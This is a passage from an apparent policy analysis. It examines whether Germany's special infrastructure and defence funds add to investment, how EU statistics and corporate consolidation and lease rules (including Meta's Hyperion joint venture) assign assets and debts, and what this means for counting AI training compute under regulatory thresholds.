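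Whether the baseline is 2024 investment or the old plan hardly matters for 2025, since both give single digits, but it matters more for later years. The council concedes that its own comparison is harsh, and that using 2024 as the baseline would raise its estimate of additional investment by €40 billion to €50 billion for 2026 to 2029. Other estimates fall in the middle. Bofinger (2025), in *Prinzipien zukunftsorientierter Finanzpolitik*, finds that around 40% of the fund's spending replaces spending from the core budget. Four months before its 86% figure, IW (2025) found that almost half the money was not additional, even though the government formally complied with the rules.

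The definition of investment can matter as much as the baseline. In her dissent to the council's report, Grimm compares planned investment for 2025 to 2029 with a continuation of the level the previous government had planned for 2025. The new plans are €170.5 billion higher if she excludes financial transactions, but only €58.3 billion higher if she includes them. Including these transactions helps the ministry's case in a comparison with 2024 but weakens it in a comparison with the old plan, which contained even more of them.

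The borrowing is not fully additional under any of these baselines, and it comes close only if the ministry's hypothetical cuts are assumed. It is still uncertain whether the fund will do reasonably well or badly after 2026, because most of the higher estimates rely on plans, and the government invested less than it planned in the first year.

### Proposals for a tighter rule

The council estimates what is at stake. If only about half of the fund's money is additional, and much of it goes to current spending, German public debt would reach 87.6% of GDP by 2035. If all of it were additional and went mainly into investment, the figure would be 79.5%, largely because the economy would be bigger. (Both simulations include the new defence borrowing.)

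Before parliament passed the rules, the Bundesrechnungshof warned that the draft law left wide room for interpretation. It asked parliament to define investment clearly, exclude staff costs and ensure that the money was additional in practice. In a later report on the fund's 2026 plan, *Investitionsoffensive mit dem Sondervermögen Infrastruktur und Klimaneutralität (SVIK) stößt an seine Grenzen*, the Bundesrechnungshof objected that the government wants the fund to strengthen growth "noticeably" but has never defined the word, so the government will have no way of telling whether the fund has worked.

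In spring 2025, the German Council of Economic Experts proposed raising the minimum ratio gradually from 10% to 12%. In its autumn report, a majority of the council wanted the government to exclude defence from both the numerator and the denominator, meet the target in actual spending, and make up any shortfall over the following three years. Alternatively, parliament could reduce the next period's permitted borrowing by the amount of the shortfall as a penalty. The majority would also bar the infrastructure fund from paying for measures that were in the climate fund's plans before 2025. An independent body would check the spending, and if the government failed to correct misuse, the fund would automatically receive less money.

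The Bundesbank would drop the 10% ratio. It proposes counting only infrastructure investment, measuring it as a share of GDP, and letting the fund pay only for the increase over 2024, when the federal government invested €31 billion by this definition. If GDP grew by 3% in a year, the first €31.9 billion of investment would have to come from outside the fund, which could pay for anything above that. The Bundesbank, too, wants the government to prove the increase with actual spending.

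This is the better of the two designs, because moving a railway line from the core budget to the fund would leave the total unchanged, so the government would gain nothing by it. The council's version still measures only the core budget. To prevent substitution, it would need a ratio close to what the government invested before the fund existed, and even a consistently calculated 10% leaves some room. The Bundesbank's rule also has drawbacks, since its narrow definition would exclude some useful spending, such as grants to hospitals, and any single base year is somewhat arbitrary. The Bundesbank accepts that an average of 2022 to 2024 would also be reasonable, though it would lower the required investment by €3 billion.

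Grimm doubts that any such rule can work. In her view, the cost of pensions, other benefits and interest is growing so fast that governments will keep looking for ways round the rules until they reform those programmes. She writes that a legal purpose is typically easy to interpret flexibly, and that the handling of the 2025 amendment is a good example. She also objects that a monitoring body with the power to cut funds would interfere with parliament's democratic right to decide the budget. She would prefer a separate infrastructure company modelled on Asfinag, which runs Austria's motorways.

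Her point about flexible interpretation is fair, but it applies much less to the Bundesbank's proposal, which tests how much money is spent and so leaves little to interpret. The democratic objection is stronger against the monitoring body than against the accounting changes. Under those changes, parliament would still decide what to spend and would lose only the ability to describe existing investment as new.

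### The defence exemption and the 2027 budget

The defence exemption does not require borrowed money to fund additional spending. The council warned in spring 2025 that the exemption's threshold of 1% of GDP was too low, because defence spending in the core budget was already significantly higher. The government could therefore borrow for part of its existing defence spending and use the freed money elsewhere.

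ifo tested this for 2025 with the method it had used for the infrastructure fund. Spending covered by the exemption rose by €17.6 billion, from €54.6 billion to €72.2 billion, while borrowing under the exemption rose by €28.6 billion. The remaining €11 billion, or 38.5%, did not lead to extra defence spending. The finance ministry called the analysis legally and methodologically flawed, as Martinez and Muenster, in *Germany disputes Ifo analysis that says it diverted third of defence-designated debt*, report. It argued that the constitution sets the threshold at 1% of GDP, whatever the government spent in 2024, and does not require the spending to be additional. The ministry is right about the law, and ifo replied that it had not been testing legality.

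In July 2026, ifo criticised the government for moving €4.2 billion of road and rail construction from the infrastructure fund to the defence budget for 2027 as "defence-relevant" transport investment. According to INSM, an employer-funded campaign group, ifo found that the core budget reaches the 10% ratio only because of this move.

Moving the cost of a bridge from the infrastructure fund to the defence budget raises the core budget's investment ratio. While the infrastructure fund pays for the bridge, the cost is not part of the ratio at all. Once the defence budget pays, the cost counts as core-budget investment in the numerator, but the defence exemption keeps it out of the denominator. With adjusted spending of €454 billion, as in 2025, moving €4.2 billion in this way would raise the ratio by about 0.9 percentage points without any additional building, and would free the same amount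 in the infrastructure fund. There can be good military reasons to strengthen a bridge so that tanks can cross it, but they do not explain why the cost should count only in the numerator. If the government had adopted the council's correction, moving the cost would not have changed the ratio.

The Bundestag adopted the 2027 budget on 27 November 2026. According to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, core budget spending will rise by €31.4 billion to about €555.9 billion, while tax revenue will rise by only €9 billion to €396.2 billion. Defence spending will grow by €27.1 billion and debt servicing costs by €11.2 billion, so the rest of the budget has to shrink slightly.

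Total borrowing in 2027 will reach €210 billion, according to Euronews' *German Bundestag approves record 2027 budget as borrowing hits €210bn* (2026). The government's plans from earlier in the year put the total at about €204 billion. In Hentze's breakdown of those plans, €85.3 billion came under the defence exemption, €54.9 billion was for the infrastructure fund and €30 billion was for the older armed forces fund. Only the remaining €33.4 billion, about a sixth of the total, was ordinary core-budget borrowing still subject to the debt brake's limit.

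## How European statistics count the special funds

Most of the borrowing that the debt brake leaves out still counts under EU limits. The EU treaties set reference values of 3% of GDP for a member state's yearly deficit and 60% for its debt. Both apply to "general government", which combines the federal government, the states, the municipalities and the social insurance funds. Each country reports its figures twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

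The European System of Accounts (ESA 2010), a set of accounting rules with the force of EU law, determines which bodies count as part of government. According to Eurostat's *Manual on Government Deficit and Debt* (2023), statisticians must follow the economic reality of a transaction, whatever its legal form.

### Who belongs to government

Statisticians classify an entity as inside or outside government by asking whether it is a separate unit, whether government controls it, and whether it is funded mainly by its sales.

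A body is a separate *institutional unit* if it can own assets, take on debt and draw up complete accounts, and makes its own decisions about its main activity. Legal personality alone isn't enough. Eurostat describes many special-purpose vehicles as running on "auto-pilot", because contracts or laws fix most of what they do in advance. Such a vehicle counts as part of whoever controls it if both are in the same country. A company with a single client is usually treated the same way. If a group turns its IT department into a company, that company still counts as part of the group unless it sells a significant part of its services to outsiders.

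A government controls an entity if it has the power to determine the entity's general policy, even if it never uses that power. A majority of the votes is enough, and so is the right to appoint or remove most of the board. Eurostat gives the example of a company in which the central government holds 30%, a public corporation 40% and a private corporation 30%. The government owns 75% of the public corporation and 10% of the private one.

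public votes: 30% + 40% = 70%

government's ownership: 30% + (75% × 40%) + (10% × 30%) = 63%

The test uses the 70% because the government can direct all of the public corporation's votes. If no single right establishes control, weaker signs together can, such as a contract that reserves an entity's whole output for government, or near-total government funding.

If an entity's sales cover at least half its costs, it is normally a market producer and stays outside general government, even if the state owns all of it. According to the European Commission's *The government accounts*, a company that sells to government generally also has to face competition and have an incentive to make a profit. Without these conditions, a ministry could move an agency out of the deficit figures by paying it fees instead of grants.

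A German special fund is not a separate legal person, so its loans are federal loans and European statistics count it as part of general government. Autobahn GmbH, which the debt brake does not cover, also counts as general government because the government controls and finances it. The Federal Printing Works is outside general government because it covers most of its costs through sales. The state development bank KfW is also outside, under special rules for banks, but statisticians can count what a public bank does on the government's behalf as government activity.

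Payments within general government cancel out in European statistics, so the €60 billion transfer to the climate fund did not change the European deficit. That deficit grows only when the fund spends money outside government. The new booking method of 2022 therefore did not affect the European figures. But in 2023 the Bundesbank warned that the method made the debt brake less effective at keeping Germany within the European limit, because spending from a fund's reserve would count toward the European deficit but no longer toward the debt brake.

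These tests would work well for computing power held by a company that owns one data centre and serves one developer. The chips would count as belonging to whoever controls the company, which might be the developer or an outside investor. But a cloud company with thousands of customers is clearly a separate unit, so under these tests its chips would never count as belonging to a developer that rents them.

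### From €13.8 billion to €119.1 billion

In 2025, €13.8 billion of federal borrowing counted toward the debt brake, while the deficit under European rules was €119.1 billion. The table shows how the two figures are related. All federal amounts come from the Bundesbank's *Public finances Monthly Report* (2026) for August.

| 2025 | € billion |
|---|---|
| **Borrowing counted under the debt brake** | **13.8** |
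| Loans and share purchases, net | 15.4 |
| Extra borrowing allowed because the economy was weak | 7.5 |
| Defence exemption | 28.6 |
| Revenue from issuing coins | 0.1 |
| **Core budget deficit** | **65.4** |
| Infrastructure fund | 24.0 |
| Armed forces fund | 19.5 |
| Climate fund (surplus) | −4.8 |
| Other funds with borrowing plans (surplus) | −2.4 |
| Remaining off-budget entities (surplus) | −17.8 |
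| **Federal deficit** | **83.8** |
| States, municipalities, social insurance and statistical adjustments | 35.3 |
| **General government deficit** | **119.1** |

(Rounding accounts for a difference of 0.1 in the federal total.)

Borrowing under the defence exemption and by the two large funds totalled €72.1 billion, about five times the amount counted under the debt brake. The surpluses listed further down come from entities such as the Economic Stabilisation Fund, which is collecting repayments on loans it made during the pandemic.

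Even the €13.8 billion was slightly over the limit of €13.5 billion, because the government put €2.5 billion into a flood relief fund that needed only €1 billion that year. It plans to use the rest from 2027. The government had done something similar on a larger scale with the climate fund, but this time the limit was in force and the transfer counted against it.

The final total is the Federal Statistical Office's figure. Brussels Signal (2026) reported it as 2.7% of GDP, while the Bundesbank's August report puts the ratio at 2.8%. The €35.3 billion above the total is the total minus the federal deficit. A full breakdown exists for 2024 in the Bundesbank's *Reporting of Government Deficits and Debt Levels* (2025), Germany's official report to Eurostat. The federal government accounted for €60.9 billion of that year's €115.3 billion deficit, the states for €21.6 billion, the municipalities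 for €21.0 billion and social insurance for €11.8 billion.

The federal government's own accounts for 2024 showed a deficit of only €46.8 billion. The biggest reason for the difference was loans. Borrowers repaid €26.5 billion to the government, which lent only €11.3 billion in new loans. The repayments brought in cash, but ESA 2010, like the debt brake, does not count them as revenue.

If the government buys shares and can expect a sufficient return, the purchase does not add to the deficit. If the money covers losses or serves a policy goal, statisticians record it as spending. In 2022 they moved €22.6 billion of federal capital injections into the deficit for this reason. The debt brake, by contrast, does not count the new capital that the government gives Deutsche Bahn.

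### Leases and public-private partnerships

ESA 2010 assigns a leased asset to its *economic owner*, the party that bears most of the risks and receives most of the rewards. If a ministry rents an office for two years, the landlord remains the economic owner and the ministry records only the rent. If the ministry leases a building for most of its useful life and bears the risk that it will lose value, statisticians treat the ministry as having bought the building with a loan.

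In a public-private partnership, a private company typically builds, finances and maintains something like a road, and the government pays for it over decades. Under the European Commission's rules, the company is the road's economic owner only if it bears the construction risk, such as cost overruns, and either the risk that the road is closed or in poor condition (availability risk) or the risk that fewer people use it than expected (demand risk). Even then, the government is the economic owner if it provides most of the financing or guarantees most of the debt.

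Suppose a company builds a €600 million road over three years, and the government then pays it €40 million a year for thirty years, or €1.2 billion in total. If the government is the economic owner, the deficit rises by €200 million in each year of construction and public debt rises by €600 million. If the company is the economic owner, neither figure rises during construction, and afterwards only the yearly fee counts toward the deficit.

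Germany makes little use of this route, as far as the accounts show. In the federal figures for 2021 to 2024, the yearly correction for tolls, partnerships and similar energy-saving contracts never exceeded €0.8 billion. But a partnership that statisticians assign to the private sector would not appear in that correction. The Bundesbank notes that other countries seem to shift more of their investment to the private sector this way.

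A test based on who bears the risks and rewards suits public debt, where the concern is who will have to pay. It suits AI thresholds less well, because a developer that rents chips for three months can train a very large model on them while bearing almost none of the risk of owning them.

### Do fiscal rules push borrowing out of sight?

Economists call it *creative accounting* when a government improves its reported figures without improving its finances. *Good, Bad or Ugly?* (Milesi-Ferretti 2000; journal version 2003) models why governments do it. In the model, a fiscal rule applies to the measured deficit, which can differ from the true one. A government weighs the risk of being caught against the drawbacks of complying with the rule. That risk depends on the size of the difference and on how transparent the budget is.

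von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, turned this idea into a test. In a simplified version of their model, a government wants its debt to rise by W, faces a deficit limit of L, reports a deficit of D and hides borrowing of S, all in percent of GDP. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

a(W − D − S)² + b(D − L)² + cS²

The first term is the government's loss from borrowing less than it wants, the second is the penalty for breaking the limit, and the third is the expected damage to its reputation from hiding debt. If the government wants to borrow 5%, the limit is 3%, and a, b and c all equal 1, it reports 3.67%, hides 0.67% and does without the remaining 0.67%. The rule therefore lowers the reported deficit by twice as much as the true one. If a recession doubles the loss from borrowing too little (a = 2), the government hides 0.8%.

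To find hidden borrowing, von Hagen and Wolff use the *stock-flow adjustment*, the amount by which debt rises beyond the year's reported deficit:

stock-flow adjustment = rise in debt − deficit

A gap between the deficit and the rise in debt in a single year can have an ordinary explanation. In 2024, Germany's debt rose by €52 billion less than its deficit, mainly because the government ran down its bank deposits. In 2025, debt rose by €144 billion, according to the Bundesbank's *German general government debt up in 2025 by €144 billion*, about €25 billion more than the deficit. Over many years, such gaps should roughly cancel out.

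Among the 15 countries that made up the EU in 2003, Finland's debt had grown since 1980 by 64 percentage points of GDP more than its deficits implied, Greece's by 43 and Germany's by 15. About a third of the German gap dates from 1995, when the federal government took over the debts of the Treuhandanstalt, the agency that had held East Germany's state companies. The German statistical office wanted to count these debts in the deficit as well. The finance minister, Theo Waigel, objected and Eurostat accepted his view, so the European count is also open to political pressure.

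The main test compares the years before and after 1998, when the EU's Stability and Growth Pact made the deficit limit binding. If governments were using stock-flow adjustments to lower their reported deficits, large adjustments should coincide with small deficits, but only once the pact applied. The correlation was −0.03 up to 1997 and −0.53 from 1998 to 2003. In the main regression for the later period, each extra percentage point of adjustment was associated with a reported deficit 0.25 points lower. The result held when von Hagen and Wolff left out Greece, whose data were unreliable. It also held when they left out Germany and France, or the countries outside the euro.

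This is good evidence that something changed around 1998, but weaker evidence of how much governments hid. The later period covers only six years, and the pact applied to all 15 countries at once, so there is no comparison group. Some of the adjustments reflect governments with surpluses buying assets instead of repaying debt. Conversely, the measure can miss public-private partnerships, which may add to neither the deficit nor the debt.

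One of the paper's stronger claims, that creative accounting is most common in recessions, is doubtful. It rests on a close negative link between stock-flow adjustments and the cyclical part of the deficit. But economists calculate the cyclical part from the state of the economy, so a government can't lower it by moving borrowing elsewhere. Taken at face value, the link also means that adjustments were smaller in recessions, when the theory predicts more creative accounting.

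The American studies that von Hagen and Wolff review are closer to the German case. When states and cities faced debt limits, they borrowed more through separate public authorities that the limits did not cover. State limits also shifted borrowing to local governments. Among 47 states, balanced-budget rules clearly improved state finances only where they were in the state constitution and an independently elected court enforced them.

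Fiscal rules still seem to do some good. In one of von Hagen and Wolff's estimates, debt growth excluding stock-flow adjustments was almost three percentage points of GDP a year lower after 1998, although the pact may not have caused all of that drop. More recent research mostly finds that such rules reduce deficits and borrowing costs, but much less of it covers creative accounting.

The Bundesbank's August 2026 report gives two newer German examples. The federal government is giving the health and long-term care insurance schemes interest-free loans for several years, which the debt brake does not count. It also plans to move some of the climate fund's income from emission permits into the core budget from 2027, with €3 billion moved that year, while the climate fund keeps receiving borrowed money from the infrastructure fund. Neither arrangement lowers Germany's deficit in European statistics,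 because all the parties belong to general government.

### A full count with a loose limit

European statistics have always counted the special funds as part of government, but this did not stop the federal government from borrowing through them. One reason is that the European deficit limit is much looser than Germany's own. In 2025, Germany's deficit was 2.7% of GDP, below both the 3% limit and the euro area average of 2.9% reported in Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 2.9% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026).

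The EU lets countries exceed their normal limits by up to 1.5% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028 for additional defence spending, and Germany has made use of this. According to the Bundesbank, the finance ministry's planned deficit for 2026 is above 3% of GDP even after subtracting the extra defence spending. But the European Commission relied on its own, more favourable forecast and did not open proceedings. It expected a deficit of 3.7% of GDP, or 2.9% after subtracting the 0.8-point increase in defence spending since 2021.

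The EU also limits how fast government spending may grow. The finance ministry forecasts that net spending will rise by about 5.75% in 2026, above the agreed ceiling of 4.5%. According to the *Opinion of the Stability Council* on the University of Jena's website, the council's advisory board still saw no breach, because Germany had spent less than allowed in 2025 and could carry the difference forward.

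The other reason is that the European total is not used to calculate the debt brake. In 2025, the federal government's structural deficit, including the special funds, was €63.1 billion or 1.4% of GDP, four times the debt brake's standard limit. The government plans deficits of 4.1% in 2027 and 4.3% in 2030 and expects to comply with the debt brake throughout, although it has not yet found all the savings this requires. An AI regulator could end up in the same position if it collected complete data on rented and affiliated chips but the legal threshold still left them out.

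The Bundesbank uses the wider count to warn that public debt would eventually exceed 100% of GDP if the deficit stayed above 4%. In November 2025 it proposed building the main aims of the European rules into Germany's own borrowing limits and phasing out the defence exemption from 2030. The government has asked a commission to recommend a reform of the debt brake, but the commission had not reported by August 2026.

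## Meta's Hyperion data centre and the accounting rules for leases and subsidiaries

Company accountants, like Eurostat, look beyond legal form when deciding which assets and debts belong to a company. Meta is building a data centre campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The campus will cost about $27 billion, and Meta has agreed to rent all of it. In March 2026, Meta's balance sheet showed its stake in the project as an investment of $2.37 billion.

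AI lawmakers could borrow the accounting rules behind this figure and count whatever computing power appears in a developer's consolidated accounts. This would save them some work, because companies already apply the rules and auditors already check that they do. Hyperion is a good test of the idea because Meta has published many of the deal's terms.

### Who owns, lends and rents

On 21 October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to develop and own the Hyperion campus (Meta, 2025). The Blue Owl funds hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. Each side pays its share of the cost, $21.6 billion for the Blue Owl funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. At the start, Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

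Most of the outside money is debt. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in a capital markets magazine, puts the bond at $27.3 billion, raised through Blue Owl and a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor. The asset manager PIMCO was among the buyers. The bond is larger than the Blue Owl funds' share of the construction cost, probably in part because the lenders expect years of interest before any rent comes in.

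Meta's leases begin in 2029, according to its quarterly report for the first three months of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Each property on the campus has an initial lease term of four years, and Meta can renew for up to 20 years in all. The rent for the initial terms totals $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Four years is short for a data centre of this size, as such leases typically run for at least ten, according to Bisnow, a property news site.

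Lenders would not normally lend $27 billion for decades if the only tenant could leave after four years. To reassure them, Meta gave the venture a *residual value guarantee*, a promise to make up the difference if the campus is worth less than a guaranteed amount when Meta leaves. The guaranteed amounts for all the properties total about $28 billion at first and fall over time. Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed total has fallen to $24 billion and the campus is worth $15 billion. If the contract's other conditions are met, Meta pays the venture $9 billion.

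The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, which would end around 2045. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). They therefore mature around 2049, when the longest possible lease would also end. If each renewal lasts four years, Meta's last chance to leave comes just as the guarantee expires. In that case, either Meta's rent or its guarantee would back the bonds for nearly their whole term.

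Meta also discloses its "maximum exposure to loss", which adds up everything it has put in or might have to pay:

| Part of Meta's exposure, March 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Investment in the venture so far | 2.37 |
| Rent for the first lease terms | 12.31 |
| Residual value guarantee | about 28 |
| Future contributions to construction (the remainder) | about 3.3 |
| **Total** | **45.99** |

This figure is an upper bound, not a forecast. To reach it, Meta would have to pay four years' rent and then leave a worthless campus, and the guarantee would have shrunk by then.

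Meta gives speed and flexibility as its reasons for the deal. It does not know how much computing power it will need in the 2030s, and a four-year lease lets it decide later. Meta was evidently not after cheaper borrowing, since IFR points out that the bond paid more than Meta's own bonds do. IFR adds that Meta doesn't seem to have so much debt that it needs to hide any. But the guarantee removes much of the flexibility, because Meta is most likely to want to leave if demand for AI computing collapses, and the campus would then also lose much of its value.

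### The consolidation tests and Enron

Whether Meta must include the whole venture in its accounts depends on a test that American accountants adopted after the energy trading company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had kept large debts in special-purpose vehicles. At the time, a company could leave such a vehicle out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it and had at-risk equity in it worth at least 3% of its assets.

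In 1997, a vehicle called Chewco bought a pension fund's half of an Enron investment partnership for $383 million. To stay off Enron's balance sheet, Chewco needed outside equity of about $11.5 million, or 3% of that price. Barclays supplied $11.4 million that Enron counted as equity, but cash from the partnership secured $6.6 million of it, so only $4.8 million, little more than 1% of the price, was at risk. In November 2001, Enron conceded that it should have consolidated Chewco and the partnership all along, which added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000.

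Chewco broke the 3% rule, but a vehicle that met it could still have been 97% debt, with the sponsor bearing nearly all the risk. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, replaced the 3% rule in 2003. Under the new rule, a company had to consolidate a vehicle if it stood to bear most of the expected losses or receive most of the expected gains. This test depended on forecasts that companies could adjust. After the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had to rescue vehicles they had left out of their accounts, FASB replaced the calculation with a judgement about who had power over the vehicle.

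The present test is in ASC 810, the section of the American rules on consolidation. For an entity like Hyperion it works as follows:

1. The company checks whether it has a *variable interest* in the entity, such as a share, a loan or a guarantee whose value depends on how the entity does.
2. It checks whether the entity is a *variable interest entity*. This is one whose owners have put in too little equity to support it, or lack the power and risks that owners usually have. For other entities, a majority of the votes normally settles the matter.
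3. It identifies the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and establishes who has the power to direct them.
4. It checks whether it could bear losses or receive benefits that might be significant to the entity.

A company that has both the power and the exposure is the "primary beneficiary" and must consolidate. *Beyond the hype*, by the newsletter writers deepquarry and McKenna, quotes a guide by the accounting firm EY that calls this test a "qualitative analysis". No set percentage makes consolidation compulsory.

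IFRS 10, the international standard, dates from 2011 and was shaped more by the 2008 financial crisis than by Enron. It applies one test to every kind of entity. An investor controls an entity if it has power over the activities that significantly affect the entity's returns, is exposed to variable returns from the entity, and can use its power to affect its own returns. The last condition distinguishes an owner from a manager who decides mainly on someone else's behalf.

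Under both standards, a company that is exposed to another entity's gains or losses consolidates that entity only if it also has power over it. A bank that provides nearly all of a company's funding through loans can lose a great deal if the company fails, but it doesn't consolidate the company for that reason alone.

### Why Meta leaves the venture out

Meta accepts that the venture is a variable interest entity, and an exposure of up to $46 billion on a $27 billion project is significant. Meta can therefore avoid consolidating the venture only if it lacks power over the activities that most affect the venture's performance. Meta manages the construction and the property, but it concluded that performance depends most on decisions about "remarketing" the campus, meaning negotiations with future tenants and sales of individual properties. Meta does not control those decisions, so it does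 not consolidate the venture.

Accountants can give a lot of weight to decisions that nobody needs to make yet, such as those that would arise only if Meta left Hyperion. IFRS 10 includes the example of an entity that only buys customers' unpaid bills and collects the money. Whoever manages the bills in default has power over the entity, even before any customer has defaulted, because nothing else can change the returns much. Similarly, Hyperion's rent is fixed by contract for four years, while the value of the campus after that could vary by billions of dollars.

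The weak point is Meta's option to renew, because remarketing matters only if Meta leaves, which Meta alone decides. Its guarantee also means a bad sale could cost Meta more than it costs the owners. The guarantee would have counted for much more under the 2003 rule, which depended on who bore most of the expected losses.

Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee either, since it does not consider a payment probable. That is reasonable if Meta expects to stay. If it leaves early, it avoids a payment only if the campus, which it built for its own needs, is still worth roughly its construction cost.

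### The auditor, the rating agencies and the critics

EY, Meta's auditor, approved the 2025 accounts without qualification but listed the treatment of Hyperion as a *critical audit matter*, a part of the audit that required especially difficult judgement. EY wrote that it was "especially challenging" to assess which activities matter most and whether Meta has the power to direct them.

Jonathan Weil, a Wall Street Journal columnist who questioned Enron's accounting in 2000, called this a red flag. He had already argued in November 2025 that some of Meta's assumptions were implausible for such a large and customised site. deepquarry and McKenna take no position on whether Meta is right, but they say a critical audit matter is not in itself a warning. Auditors must report such matters whenever a judgement is hard, and EY found that Meta's accounting complied with the rules. Both sources still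 think this one deserves attention, because it is new and concerns a specific transaction. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, also said in December 2025 that AI data centres raise difficult questions about consolidation and leases.

S&P, the only agency to rate the bond, gave it an A+, one step below Meta's own rating, which suggests that it saw the debt as nearly as safe as Meta's. In February 2026 another rating agency, Moody's, said in an opinion that referred to Hyperion that the disclosures of large cloud and internet companies "may not show the full picture" of what these companies owe. IFR found it hard to see how Meta could bear so much of the risk and still keep the project off its balance sheet. ASC 810 allows this because bearing a project's risk does not amount to having power over it.

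The same column predicted that Hyperion might not become a template, because another auditor could judge a similar deal differently. Less than five months later, a BlackRock-led group began raising at least $12 billion for a Meta data centre in El Paso, Texas. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* that the group owns 80%, while Meta owns 20% and will rent the campus. She also cites a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that found $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations at the five biggest American technology firms. In July, Meta also raised its planned investment in Hyperion to more than $50 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*.

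### How a lease gets onto the balance sheet

Meta can keep the venture out of its accounts, but it must eventually include the rent. Until about 2019, a company could rent an asset for years under an ordinary lease and show only each year's rent as a cost, so an airline could fly a fleet of rented planes without listing them among its assets. In 2016, the International Accounting Standards Board estimated that listed companies had $3.3 trillion of lease commitments, more than 85% of which were not on their balance sheets.

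Under IFRS 16, the international standard on leases, and ASC 842, its American counterpart, tenants must now record most leases on their balance sheets. When the asset becomes available, the tenant records the present value of future rent as a liability and the right to use the property during the lease as a "right-of-use asset". The American rules still distinguish finance leases, which resemble a purchase on credit, from operating leases such as Meta's at Hyperion, but both now go on the balance sheet.

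How much goes there depends on the length of the lease, and a renewal counts only if the tenant is reasonably certain to use it. Take Hyperion's rent of about $3.1 billion a year, paid at the end of each year, and a discount rate of 5% (an assumption for this example). Over the first four years, the debt would be

3.08 ÷ 1.05 + 3.08 ÷ 1.05² + 3.08 ÷ 1.05³ + 3.08 ÷ 1.05⁴ ≈ $10.9 billion.

If Meta were reasonably certain to stay for 20 years at the same rent, the same calculation would give about $38 billion. The difference comes only from a judgement about what Meta will do from 2033 onward.

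Some lease commitments stay off the tenant's balance sheet. A tenant may leave out leases of 12 months or less, and it leaves out payments that vary with use. If a developer leases a cluster for three years and pays only for the hours it runs the chips, with no minimum, it records no debt for the lease.

Leases that have not yet begun appear only in the notes to the accounts. Meta reported $182.88 billion of these leases in March 2026, mainly for data centres and space in other companies' data centres. The figure was $355.7 billion by the end of September, according to InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Unlike a transfer to Germany's climate fund under the 2022 rules, a lease counts only once the tenant can use the asset, which is a better rule for computing power.

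Service contracts are the other large group. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September Meta also had $454.52 billion of contracts that it cannot cancel. Much of this is for computing power in other companies' clouds. The total was nearly double the $237.67 billion in March.

### Chips by the hour

A contract contains a lease only if it gives the customer control over the use of an *identified asset* for a period of time. To have control, the customer must receive substantially all the economic benefit from using the asset and have the right to decide how and for what purpose it is used. If the supplier can swap the asset for another whenever that suits its business, there is no identified asset and the contract is for a service.

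Cloud computing usually fails on this last point. A developer can rent 1,000 chips of a certain type by the hour, but the provider chooses the machines and can move the work if a server breaks or another customer needs the space. The developer records the bill as an expense. The chips appear as assets in the accounts of the provider or of whoever leases them to the provider.

Such a service can be very large. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second:

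50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 16 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. At $2.50 per chip-hour (also an assumption), it would cost $270 million. Once the developer has paid, its balance sheet shows no chips and no debt.

The line between a lease and a service is not always clear. A provider that builds a cluster for one developer and reserves it for five years may have no practical way to swap the machines, and the contract may then be a lease. But if the provider keeps a realistic right to substitute other chips, the developer could train the same model without recording a lease.

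One of Meta's contracts covers computing power that would be difficult to assign to a company under almost any rule. Meta must buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but the amount falls if the provider sells the capacity to somebody else. Until the provider finds another customer, Meta is committed to paying for chips that it may never use.

### Who decides what runs on the chips

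Consolidated accounts would help a compute regulator track chips held by subsidiaries, because a developer that moves its chips into a wholly owned company still has to report them with its own. AI laws that count affiliates rely on a similar idea of corporate control. However, the accounts can lead a regulator to attribute chips to the wrong company when they are rented or held by a jointly owned entity.

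For example, the compute provider CoreWeave borrows money to buy chips and secures the loans on contracts with particular customers. In March 2026, it signed a loan of $8.5 billion, reportedly secured on contracts with Meta. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the company owes the money and must deliver the capacity, while the customer holds the options in the contract and its obligation to pay depends on delivery. Financially, the chips belong to CoreWeave, which loses money if it delivers late, but a regulator who wants to know which company is training a large model on them has to look at the customer.

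At Hyperion, the main accounting question is who would find the next tenant, because that determines who has power over the venture. This question differs even more from a regulator's, since the answer matters to a regulator only if another developer actually moves in. Meta will decide what runs on the campus from 2029, even though it does not consolidate the venture.

The $27 billion also pays only for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, not for chips. If Meta buys the chips itself, they will appear on its own balance sheet, which already included $106 billion of servers and network equipment in March 2026. The dispute over Hyperion's debt therefore matters much less to anyone counting computing power than it does to investors. That would change if such a venture also owned the chips. A regulator that relied on the consolidation test alone might then find that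 nobody's total included them, because investment funds often record a company they own as a single investment instead of consolidating it.

The accounts can also count too much. The table compares five arrangements, assuming in each case that the developer uses any exemption it can.

| Arrangement | Chips in the developer's consolidated accounts? | Who decides what runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer buys chips for its own use | Yes | Developer |
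| Developer leases particular chips for three years at a fixed rent | Yes, as a right of use | Developer |
| Developer leases the same chips for 11 months | No | Developer |
| Developer rents cloud capacity by the hour | No | Developer |
| Developer's subsidiary rents out its own chips by the hour | Yes | The subsidiary's customers |

The developer could train the same model in each of the middle three rows. If a threshold counted only the chips on the balance sheet, a developer could stay below it by signing 11-month leases, though it would be somewhat less sure of next year's supply.

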